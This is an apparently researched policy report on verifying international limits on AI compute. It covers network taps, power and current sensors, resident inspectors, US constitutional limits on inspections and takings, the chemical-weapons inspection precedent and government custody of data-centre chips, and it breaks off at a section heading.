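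For a single question to a chatbot, the cycle would run as follows.

1. The question enters the data centre through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. Every cable to the outside passes through a tap, and guards make sure that there are no other connections.
2. The tap calculates a *hash* of each batch of traffic, a short code that serves as its fingerprint. The same data always produce the same hash, and in practice nobody can find different data that produce it too.
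3. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter on the cable gives the operator an identical copy of the signal, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The operator stores the original traffic with a list of what each part was, for instance an answer from a certain approved model. The hashes are a *commitment*, because the operator can no longer alter the data without creating a mismatch.
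5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching data to a secure room in its own facility.
6. Each side has its own computer in that room. Both computers check the data against the hash, run the declared model again on the same question with the same settings, and compare the answer with the recorded one.
7. The computers then test whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model was on the approved list. If they agree, they release a short result to both sides, and the question and answer stay in the room.

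The operator fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data do not match the hash. If the re-run gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, because the operator may have lied about the model or there may have been a technical fault. They also investigate when their computers give conflicting results, and in that case no result leaves the room.

No computer in this design needs to be trusted by both sides. Baker and colleagues describe a variant with a small *trusted cluster*, in which the verifier supplies and runs the computers while the operator controls the outer room and what leaves it. They would check a training run in a similar way. The operator saves copies of the model during training, and the verifier re-runs randomly chosen segments to check whether each copy leads to the next. Researchers have found ways to fake such records, so the verifier also needs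 tests to detect fakes.

The verifier can work with a small sample. As in tracing chips, if a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching the operator (1 − 0.999^3,200). That chance is the same whether the data centre has a million records or a billion.

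Whether that is good enough depends on what the operator could do with the computing it reports falsely. In a data centre with 20,000 H100s, 0.1% of the computing equals the output of 20 chips, which would need 584 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP at half their rated 8-bit speed. A verifier who re-ran 100 records a day would have a 95% chance of catching the operator within 30 days. If the operator falsified 1%, the equivalent of 200 chips could finish the run in 58 days, but the same 100 checks a day would have a 63% chance of catching it on the first day and a more than 99% chance within five days. These figures assume that every record represents the same amount of computing and that a re-run always exposes a false record.

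They also cover only work that leaves a record. Taps on the outside cables produce no evidence of a job that sends nothing out. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limit because they aim to stop the operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. To see more of what happens inside, a verifier would have to tap the links between the chips. Baker and colleagues point out that tapping every one of those links would require companies to redesign some of their most advanced networking hardware.

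Re-runs are not yet exact either, because the same model can give slightly different results on different machines. A verifier who tolerates small differences leaves some room for concealed data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips, all serving users at full capacity, could leak about 40 megabits per second this way. In this worst case, a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out in under three days. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable would fix this, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released some with its V4 model in April 2026.

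Both sides would have to keep people at the site. The verifier's staff would watch who enters, which machines they touch, and whether anyone has changed the cabling. The operator's staff would make sure that the verifier's people and devices do not steal its secrets. Cankaya doubts that seals and tamper-proof casings will replace guards any time soon. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the Abilene campus, 1% of the capital cost would be $312 million.

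In late 2026 this system consists of designs and small prototypes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention physical taps that the company Ulyssean built in 2025 and Amodo Design in 2026, but Cankaya and colleagues had not yet built their full gateway when they published. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap, Amodo Design graded 17 strands of engineering work the approach needs and counted only four as active. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends starting with a data centre that only runs finished models, and lists open questions about whether manufacturers could make enough secure taps in time.

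Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reported in July 2026 that the monitoring technology in one American–Chinese plan would take one to two years to prepare. That estimate may be optimistic, since its author had recommended grants to organisations that work on the technology. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* also gives reason for caution, reporting that a workshop on the subject drew about 40 people and that the field was short of money and engineers.

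### What a power reading can rule out

Power sensors are easier to add to an existing data centre than network taps, and the operator cannot falsify the readings if the verifier controls the sensor. Every operation uses energy, so a limit on energy is also a limit on computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight that limit is.

A chip's energy use only loosely indicates how much work it has done, because the energy per operation varies a great deal. Measurements on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves.

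The remaining uncertainty, β (beta), is the largest amount of undeclared computing that the reading cannot exclude, divided by the most the chip could have done in that time in the declared number format. A β of 0 would let the verifier exclude all undeclared work, while a β of 1 means that a whole chip's worth of work could be missing from the declaration. β can exceed 1 because chips are faster in some number formats than in the declared one.

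Two things limit the undeclared work: the energy that the declaration leaves unexplained, and the time for which the chip was free. β is the smaller of these two limits:

energy limit = (h × d + o) / c

capacity limit = (1 − h) × g

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, *d* is the uncertainty about the energy per declared operation, and *o* is the uncertainty about overhead such as idle power, spread over all the operations the chip could have performed. *c* is the least energy an undeclared operation can use, and *g* is the chip's top speed in the undeclared format divided by its top speed in the declared format.

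If the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the measurements give *d* = 1.09, *o* = 0.132 and *c* = 0.51 picojoules, and *g* = 2. The worst case is *h* = 0.42, where the two limits meet. The energy limit there is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) / 0.51 = 1.16, and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. A verifier who has only a meter and a confirmed number format therefore cannot rule out undeclared work that exceeds the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

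This figure is cautious because it assumes that every uncertainty takes its worst value at once. In a test with real runs, Kimpson and colleagues found that a chip could do undeclared work equal to 0.41 of its capacity without producing a suspicious energy total. The true worst case for the A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information narrows the bound. Each row of this table keeps everything in the rows above it.

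| What the verifier knows or assumes | Quantity that changes | β |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use and the declared number format | – | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | *d* falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much energy as the language-model calculations in the tests | *c* rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
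| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead varies less | Uncertainty about overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

The table's figure of 0.059 is much less certain than it looks. The last two steps depend on assumptions about the operator's actions that the verifier cannot confirm with a meter. Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, which nobody can yet observe reliably. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1. The uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules after a re-run is also assumed, based on the small differences between chips of the same model. If the verifier's hardware came from a different manufacturer, β might be 0.54 at that step.

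The measurements cover single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues give no figure for a whole data centre. If 0.059 applied to a data centre with 20,000 H100s, the undeclared share could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about ten days and a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.7 years. Energy readings could therefore help enforce a rule about the largest models, but they could not enforce the draft agreement's limit even under the most favourable assumptions.

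Electrical measurements are better at revealing what kind of work a chip does. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a probe on the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of the declared work, which was idling and running a finished model, and raised an alarm when the current looked different. Unlike Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, it learned without examples of forbidden work. It still detected all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

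One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 2,000 false alarms an hour across 20,000 chips. A verifier could reduce that number by reacting only when many chips trigger alarms together, as they would in a large training run, but nobody has tested this.

The method also depends on a clean recording of the declared work. If the operator can interfere with it, the program may miss training without any sign that something is wrong. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording as well as guard the probe, and should sometimes run a known training job to check that the program still detects it. Baker and colleagues add that precise measurements might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

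### Resident inspectors and prior approval

Physical inspection is the only one of these methods that a government could use widely right away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as deployable now. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore relies on inspectors at first and adds technical methods as they mature.

Article IV of the draft sets out the approval procedure for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer submits its training code, an estimate of the total FLOP and the number of chips it will use, and gives the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. The developer may go ahead if the technical body does not reply within 30 days, but the body can extend this deadline. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

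Article VII provides for continuous on-site verification of what the chips do. The methods include inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-runs of declared work. If these methods cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

That last rule matters a great deal in 2026, because an inspector can count chips and hours but cannot see what a running chip computes. A developer with approval for 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s needs about 28 hours if the chips run at half their rated 8-bit speed. If inspectors cut the power after 28 hours, the run cannot go far beyond the approved size, whatever code the developer used. A data centre that serves customers around the clock has no such stopping point, so inspectors there would also need network limits, taps or power sensors.

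Inspectors also give staff someone to report violations to. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between verifiers and employees, so that an employer cannot easily keep a whistleblower away from them. A large project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. But a state that broke the rules would choose a smaller, more loyal team, and AI systems that take over research work will reduce the number of people who need to know about the violation.

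Rival countries have stationed inspectors at each other's factories before. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile plant, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. But a missile's size changes little from year to year. AMC Insights (2026) notes that the chemical-weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so AI inspectors would have to revise their procedures constantly.

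### Why ownership matters less than control of the sensors

The results of these methods depend on who installed the equipment, who guards it, and whether inspectors can reach it, not on who owns the chips. A probe on a power cable gives the same reading in a ministry's data centre as in Oracle's, and a tap produces the same hashes.

A government that holds the chips needs much less of this for its own monitoring. It controls the building, the power meters and the network, so it does not need sealed taps to protect its readings from a private operator. To find out what remote customers are running, it can require its own software layer or attach power probes to the machines. A government that hires a contractor to run the site loses part of this advantage, because the contractor's staff could alter the records.

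A regulator who leaves the chips with a private owner needs more independent evidence, but does not have to assume that everyone in the country is colluding. The chip maker, the host and the developer are often separate companies, and their accounts may contradict one another. Sealed power sensors, sales records and occasional inspections might be enough for this regulator, even at sites where a foreign verifier would want every layer of verification.

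State custody would not reduce a foreign verifier's work. Cankaya's design already assumes that the operator and its government act together, so it would need the same taps, sensors and guards if a ministry held the chips instead of a company. Access could become harder if the ministry treated the site as secret. If the chips stay in private hands, however, the government can promise foreign inspectors access only if its own law lets it put them and their equipment in a company's building.

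## What the law lets a government do in a private data centre

Two amendments to the US Constitution largely determine what American officials may do in a company's building. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying "just compensation". Congress could probably authorise all the on-site monitoring in the 2025 draft agreement without breaching either, but it would have to decide when officials need a judge's approval and when the government has to pay.

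| Power | What a monitor gains | Main legal limit in the United States | Must the government pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A register of chips, owners and customers | Companies can seek a review before any penalty for withholding records | No |
| Licensing | Conditions that the company must meet to operate | Conditions on access must fit the risk | Usually not |
| Inspection | A direct look at machines and records | Consent or a warrant, except in a few industries | Usually not |
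| Compulsory monitoring devices | Continuous readings | A permanent device on private property can be a taking | Often, unless a licence requires the device or the company owns it |
| Shutdown order | An end to the forbidden use | A hearing, before or soon after | Usually not |
| Compulsory purchase | Possession of the chips | An act of Congress and a public purpose | Yes, normally the market price |

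### Reporting and licensing

The US government briefly had a reporting rule for data centres. The 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 50,500 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed, so the rule covered only the very largest sites. It lapsed with the order in January 2025.

Most other American rules on data centres themselves concern land, power and pollution. An operator needs local planning permission and usually a state air permit for its diesel generators, but there is no general federal licence for running a data centre.

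The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 500 H100s, to report their energy and water use every year. An EU cybersecurity law called NIS2 requires data-centre and cloud companies to manage security risks and to give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. National authorities can inspect the larger companies on site. The UK named data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought government help in emergencies but no new duties. In November 2025, ministers introduced a bill that proposed security and incident-reporting duties for data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if they serve only their owner.

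These rules would help a European regulator locate large sites, but not identify their customers or learn what the chips compute. The EU's AI Act covers the size of training runs, but it puts the duties on the model's developer rather than the data centre where the model was trained.

A licence gives a government more leverage than a reporting duty, because a company may not operate without the licence. Officials can attach conditions to it, as BIS does with export licences for chips and nuclear regulators do with reactors. A data-centre licence could require a register of chip serial numbers, daily totals of the FLOP each customer uses, and sealed power sensors. Under the law on takings, it could also spare the government from paying for access.

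### Warrants and the hotel register

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho could refuse to admit a federal workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. But to get an *administrative warrant*, an inspector only has to show that a neutral plan selected the business, not that the business has broken a rule.

The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless search in which police found stolen vehicles at a Brooklyn junkyard. Such inspections must serve a substantial government interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must make them regular and predictable enough to replace a warrant.

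The case closest to a cloud host's situation is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that let police officers read a hotel's guest register on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The city could still require hotels to keep the register, but it had to let owners take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before penalising them. The Court added that in 45 years it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, the legal scholar Rory Little read the 5–4 decision as narrowing the exception for closely regulated industries.

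Like a motel, a cloud host keeps records of its customers but mostly doesn't know what they use its chips for. Google, now the largest owner of AI chips, filed a brief supporting the motel owners in *Patel*. Under the reasoning in that case, Congress could require hosts to record who their customers are and how many chips they use. It could also let officials demand those records with an administrative subpoena, a simple form that an agency can issue without evidence of wrongdoing. The host would only need a way to contest the demand before complying. Federal agencies already had about 335 separate powers to issue such subpoenas in 2002.

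It is uncertain whether AI data centres could become a fifth closely regulated industry. Mining qualified partly because it is so hazardous, and under the draft agreement's premise, large training runs are far more dangerous than mines. But the Court rejected a similar argument about hotels because they are not dangerous in themselves and criminals can misuse almost any business premises. A judge could easily take the same view of a building where most of the chips are used to select advertisements. The Court also considers an industry's history of regulation, and data centres have little. Congress would first have to write detailed rules for them, and including a warrant procedure would be safer than relying entirely on this exception.

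The warrant procedure could cause delay, which matters more for chips than for guest registers. Los Angeles argued that owners would use the time to falsify their records. The Court answered that an officer can get a warrant without telling the owner, or guard the register until the hearing. Guarding a data centre's records would not stop its chips from running, and 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's upper limit, in about 28 hours. A statute would therefore have to let inspectors pause a suspicious job while a judge considers the owner's objection.

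Permanent inspection is harder to justify under existing law. The Supreme Court has approved a law under which inspectors visited mines at least four times a year, but Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. A warrant normally covers a particular visit, so a licence condition would be a better basis for continuous access.

### When access or equipment counts as a taking

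In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the owner of an apartment building in New York objected to a state law that made her accept a television company's cable on her roof. The state had set the usual compensation at one dollar. The Supreme Court held that any permanent physical occupation of property, however small, is a taking.

A network tap in a private data centre is hard to distinguish from that cable. But the Court also suggested that a law requiring landlords to install equipment they would own, such as smoke detectors, would raise a different question. A government could therefore try to avoid a compensation claim by making the operator buy and own the tap. A sealed meter owned by the company might satisfy a domestic regulator, but a foreign verifier would want its own device, and the government would probably have to pay for the space it occupies.

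A taking is lawful if the government pays for it. The government should owe little for putting a few devices on a data centre's outside cables, because they take up very little space. It could owe far more if trade secrets leaked, because the Supreme Court has treated them as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

Requiring an owner to let people in can also be a taking. California let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In June 2021 the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this was a taking in itself, as SCOTUSblog's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* records. JURIST's *US Supreme Court rules for property owners in California agricultural union organizing* (2021) quotes the opinion's list of ways a government can authorise an invasion of property, which includes cables.

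In dissent, Justice Breyer worried that the decision would threaten ordinary inspections, from food examinations to checks on preschools, according to Lewis & Clark Law School. The majority replied that a right of access is generally not a taking if the government requires it in exchange for a permit, licence or registration. Courthouse News reports that Chief Justice Roberts distinguished union access from a health and safety inspection because union access had nothing to do with any benefit the growers received or any danger to the public. *Applying the Takings Clause to Regulatory Access* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) therefore predicted that the decision would have limited impact on regulators.

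For this exception to apply, the access must have an essential connection to the benefit or the risk and be roughly proportionate to it, as Sachs (2022) explains in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*. If the purpose of the licence is to prevent dangerous training runs, power sensors in a hall with 20,000 chips would probably meet these conditions, but permanent inspectors for a cabinet of 17 chips might not.

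Owners would also argue that running computers is an ordinary business and that permission to do it is not a benefit. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The government compared this to *Monsanto*, where a pesticide maker had to give up secret data to get its product registered. The Court rejected the comparison because pesticides, unlike raisins, are dangerous. A court's view of a data-centre licence might therefore depend on whether the judges consider AI training dangerous, and Congress could influence this by setting out evidence of the danger in the statute.

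### Switching the chips off, or buying them

Officials can sometimes stop dangerous work before any hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close a surface mine that threatened the public. The Court allowed this because the owner could get a hearing soon afterwards. Congress could give data centre inspectors a similar power.

A shutdown order would probably not require compensation for the chips. American courts are much more likely to award compensation when the government takes possession of property than when it restricts its use. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a case about beachfront land, the Supreme Court remarked that owners of movable goods should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless. Land and buildings have stronger protection, but an operator forbidden to run AI chips could still use the building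 for something else.

Taking the chips away is different because the government might have to pay the owner. *Horne* involved what the Congressional Research Service's *United States Off the Hook for Vacated Terror Judgment against Libya* (2018) calls a physical appropriation of property. The Court required payment even though the raisins were movable and the growers had kept a claim to part of the proceeds. An owner who had to move a small cluster into a monitored building could make a similar argument, despite keeping title and remote use. Scher and colleagues suggest voluntary purchase and subsidised space, either of which would avoid the dispute.

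The government can buy property without the owner's consent under a power called *eminent domain*. It needs a public purpose, which courts interpret broadly, and authority from Congress. In 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that no law allowed it. The government normally pays market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For land, federal law lets the government take title at once by depositing its own estimate of the price, and any dispute over the amount can be settled later. Congress could create the same procedure for chips.

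The AI chips in the United States would cost the government about $450 billion at 2025 prices. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year, or $31,250 each. The estimate assumes that the United States has 72% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The actual cost could be well below this, because older chips lose value quickly and newer ones provide more computing power per dollar. If the government had already banned large training runs, the market price would have fallen too, and the owners would argue that the government should not profit from a fall it had caused.

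American law therefore makes state custody much more expensive than oversight or a shutdown. A government can end a forbidden use by ordering the chips switched off, and it can get continuous readings by requiring sensors. But it would have to buy the chips to take possession of them, and it would then need people who could run them.

### Foreign inspectors in American chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has brought foreign inspectors into private plants under these constitutional rules. Companies that handle certain chemicals in large enough amounts declare them to their own government. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors to check the declarations.

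The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by risk. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous, Schedule 2 contains direct ingredients of weapons that industry uses in moderate amounts, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals are also open to inspection, because they could switch to making weapons. These plants are the nearest equivalent to a data centre, where the same machines can do permitted or forbidden work.

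The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 set out the American procedure:

1. The OPCW notifies the State Department, which notifies the plant. BIS asks the company whether it consents.
2. The company may refuse for any reason or none. The government then asks a judge for an administrative warrant, normally without the company present.
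3. The judge must promptly issue the warrant if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant and that the OPCW followed its selection procedure. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, the OPCW has to choose plants at random, with weights for geography and for what it knows about each site.
4. The company briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. They tour the site, follow the process lines and compare the records with the declaration. An American official leads a host team that accompanies them and decides whether each request for access is reasonable.
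5. The inspectors finish within 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and within 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or other organic plant, unless the host team extends the time. They discuss a draft of their findings with the host team before both leaders sign it.

Congress put chemical companies in a strong position. Under the Implementation Act, judges may not issue an administrative warrant for a third routine inspection in a year at a plant outside Schedule 1, and warrants for Schedule 3 and other organic plants are subject to a national limit of 20 routine inspections a year. The Act also bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right to get a federal contract or benefit. For chemicals, Congress therefore gave up much of the leverage that a licence condition could provide.

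The limits on suspicion-based visits matter more to a foreign verifier. The treaty lets one state demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in another. If the American owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires evidence that someone has probably broken the law. The President can also deny any inspection that may threaten national security. These terms would do little to reassure a Chinese official who suspected a secret cluster in Texas, because the President, who is the person most likely to have authorised a secret government project, could also keep the inspectors out.

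### Protecting trade secrets during an inspection

During an inspection, a chemical company can cover sensitive equipment with shrouds, black out unrelated parts of its records and choose a route that avoids certain areas. It has to identify its own secrets, because the host team will not protect unmarked information. Samples may not leave the United States for analysis. Inspectors get no access to financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it.

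The Implementation Act also exempts confidential business information from disclosure under freedom-of-information law, and an official who wilfully leaks it faces up to five years in prison. The same section covers the OPCW's employees. A company can sue the US government if an international inspector takes or reveals its secrets, but the U.S. Code's *Civil liability of United States* requires it to present evidence of this first.

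The first hundred American inspections produced no reported loss of confidential business information, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008). Some losses may have gone unreported, but companies would have had good reason to complain about them.

These protections would need rewriting for AI. BIS advises chemical plants to log off their computers before inspectors arrive, and research data are off limits. In a data centre, inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves, and the code and training data are research data. Cankaya's design includes a secure room where computers check the material and release only a short result. This would protect confidential material during an inspection, as a shroud does in a chemical plant.

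### How many inspections this produces

OPCW (2026) reported 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2, 10 at Schedule 3 and 130 at other chemical plants. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned that travel costs, security problems and restrictions in several countries might stop it from completing the 2026 programme. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported a return to 241 inspections.

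In the UK, for example, inspectors rarely reach any one plant. British law requires companies to admit them, and the national authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The country received five inspections in 2025. Three were at industrial sites, all in the category of other organic chemicals, for which 66 organisations had filed declarations. From 2021 to 2025, inspectors made 16 visits in that category, while about 70 organisations declared each year. At that rate, an average organisation would wait 22 years for a visit.

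Monitoring AI chips continuously would take far more inspection time than the chemical inspections do. If all the 2025 inspections outside Schedule 1 had lasted the standard maximum, which was 96 hours for 49 of them and 24 hours for the other 140, they would have taken 8,064 hours. A team stationed permanently at one data centre would be on site for 8,760 hours a year, more than the OPCW's teams spent at 189 chemical plants around the world. The chemical inspections are a convincing precedent for admitting foreigners to private plants while protecting secrets, but a poor guide to the staff and money that continuous monitoring would need.

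### Reaching data centres in other countries

A government can also regulate a foreign data centre through the company that runs it. International law recognises a state's authority over its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. The United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data stored in other countries.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far this reaches. They collected public information up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there.

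| Nationality of operator | Share of all projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country, excluding the US and China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fairly few projects, but these were the expensive ones. Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is on American soil. If investment is a fair measure of capacity, the US government has legal power over 76% of the world total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48), or about 80% for AI data centres.

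These figures are rough. If American companies run every project whose operator is unknown, the 76% would rise to 93%. The data probably omit many projects in China, where American operators are rare, and including them would lower the figure. Some of the planned projects may never open.

A government also has less power over a data centre when it has jurisdiction over the operator but not the territory. The US government could order an American host in Dublin to send it customer records, keep daily FLOP totals or close an account. It could not send inspectors into the building without Ireland's permission, and Irish or EU law might forbid the host from complying with some of its orders. Richardson and colleagues expect governments to settle such conflicts through diplomacy. Their list of operators also includes Equinix, whose main business is colocation, renting space to customers who run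 their own servers, so an order to it would reveal little about what the chips compute.

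## How state custody would work and what it shows the government

A government can hold the chips itself instead of negotiating over warrants, sensors and licence conditions. Governments have run supercomputers for decades, so this arrangement has a longer record than most monitoring proposals, though on much smaller machines than the data centres AI companies now build.

### Forms of custody

| Form | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Example |
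|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned, government-run | The government | Public employees | The Joule supercomputer at the National Energy Technology Laboratory |
| Government-owned, contractor-run | The government | A company or university under contract | The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Purchase of small clusters only | The government, below a certain size | Either | None yet |
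| Private machines on government land | Companies | Companies | Data centres planned at four Department of Energy sites |

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, the contractor is a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle. The department owns the site and can replace the contractor. This arrangement is attractive partly because contractors can pay more than ordinary federal salaries, which stop just below $200,000, far less than AI companies offer experienced engineers.

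Buying only the small clusters would be fairly cheap. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that compiles price guides, puts a server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000 in 2026, so a cluster of 100 chips would cost $3.1 million to $4 million. The purchases would relieve inspectors of the sites that are most expensive to watch. But they would miss owners who are hiding chips, because those owners would not come forward to sell.

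Keeping private machines on government land counts as state custody only if officials control the building. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina where private developers could build AI data centres. A government that only leases out the land knows about as much as the landlord of a colocation building. But it can add conditions to the lease, and AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for binding conditions on such projects. These could include sensors and inspections.

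### Why a shareholding is not custody

In 2026 President Trump wanted a different kind of public ownership, in which AI companies would voluntarily give the government shares. OpenAI proposed a 5% stake, in talks that Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described as very preliminary. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to a report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). OpenAI hoped its competitors would do the same, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would.

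Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill he introduced on 18 June. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, and a seven-member commission, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. The shares are worth an estimated $7 trillion, the figure in the title of his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

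Neither plan would give the government custody of any chips. OpenAI rents most of the chips it uses, so a government that bought every share in the company would still get few of them. It could instead buy more than a million H100s for $42.6 billion at 2026 server prices.

Owning shares would give the government some information. A small shareholder gets the company's accounts and, in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, can ask to inspect certain corporate records for a proper purpose. These records, such as board minutes, don't show what ran on which machine. Board seats would be more useful. Latitude Media argues that a government with board seats could weigh in on where a company builds data centres and how it buys power. A government director could also ask for records of computer use, and the company would find it hard to refuse a commission with half the votes, though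 its own staff would still write those records.

A stake also gives the government a reason to be lenient with the company it monitors. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, which would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. But officials don't need shares to intervene. Washington delayed the release of GPT-5.6 only days before OpenAI floated its 5% offer, according to Tom's Hardware.

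### One transfer, from the inventory to the first outside user

Suppose the government takes over a data centre with 20,000 H100s, in 2,500 servers of eight, and leaves the chips in place. It has to control the doors and the network before it announces the takeover, because an owner with a week's notice could remove some of the chips or use them for a last training run. At half their rated 8-bit speed, the 20,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours.

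Technicians then take an inventory by reading the serial number of every chip and comparing the list with the manufacturer's sales records. If each server takes 15 minutes, ten people need about eight working days. Customers' data and models are still on the machines, so the government has to let customers copy them out under supervision or keep the service running for them during the count. It also has to replace the passwords, firmware and management software, or the former operator's engineers might still be able to log in.

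Those engineers are also the people who know how the cooling and the network behave. The quickest solution is to hire their employer as the contractor, just as the Department of Energy hires contractors to run its laboratories. The government would then want its own people to control the power meters and the job records.

The servers would cost $625 million to $800 million at IntuitionLabs' prices. The cost of the building depends on how much power it must supply. Each H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so this one would need about 28 megawatts. IntuitionLabs lists conventional data centres at $7 million to $12 million per megawatt, which puts the building at about $200 million to $340 million. The servers and building would together cost between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour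 would cost up to $20 million a year.

Finally, the government has to decide who may use the machines. The main American model is INCITE, a programme that allocates up to 60% of the time on the Department of Energy's largest open supercomputers, at Oak Ridge and Argonne in Illinois. Researchers apply in spring and describe what they want to compute, with which program and for how many hours. Outside scientists judge each proposal's merit, and specialists judge whether the program will run well on the machine. Successful projects start the following January. A start-up could not plan its work that far ahead, so the government would need a faster procedure for commercial users. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, has opened one for AI companies and decides on applications in days or weeks.

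### The cost of taking everything

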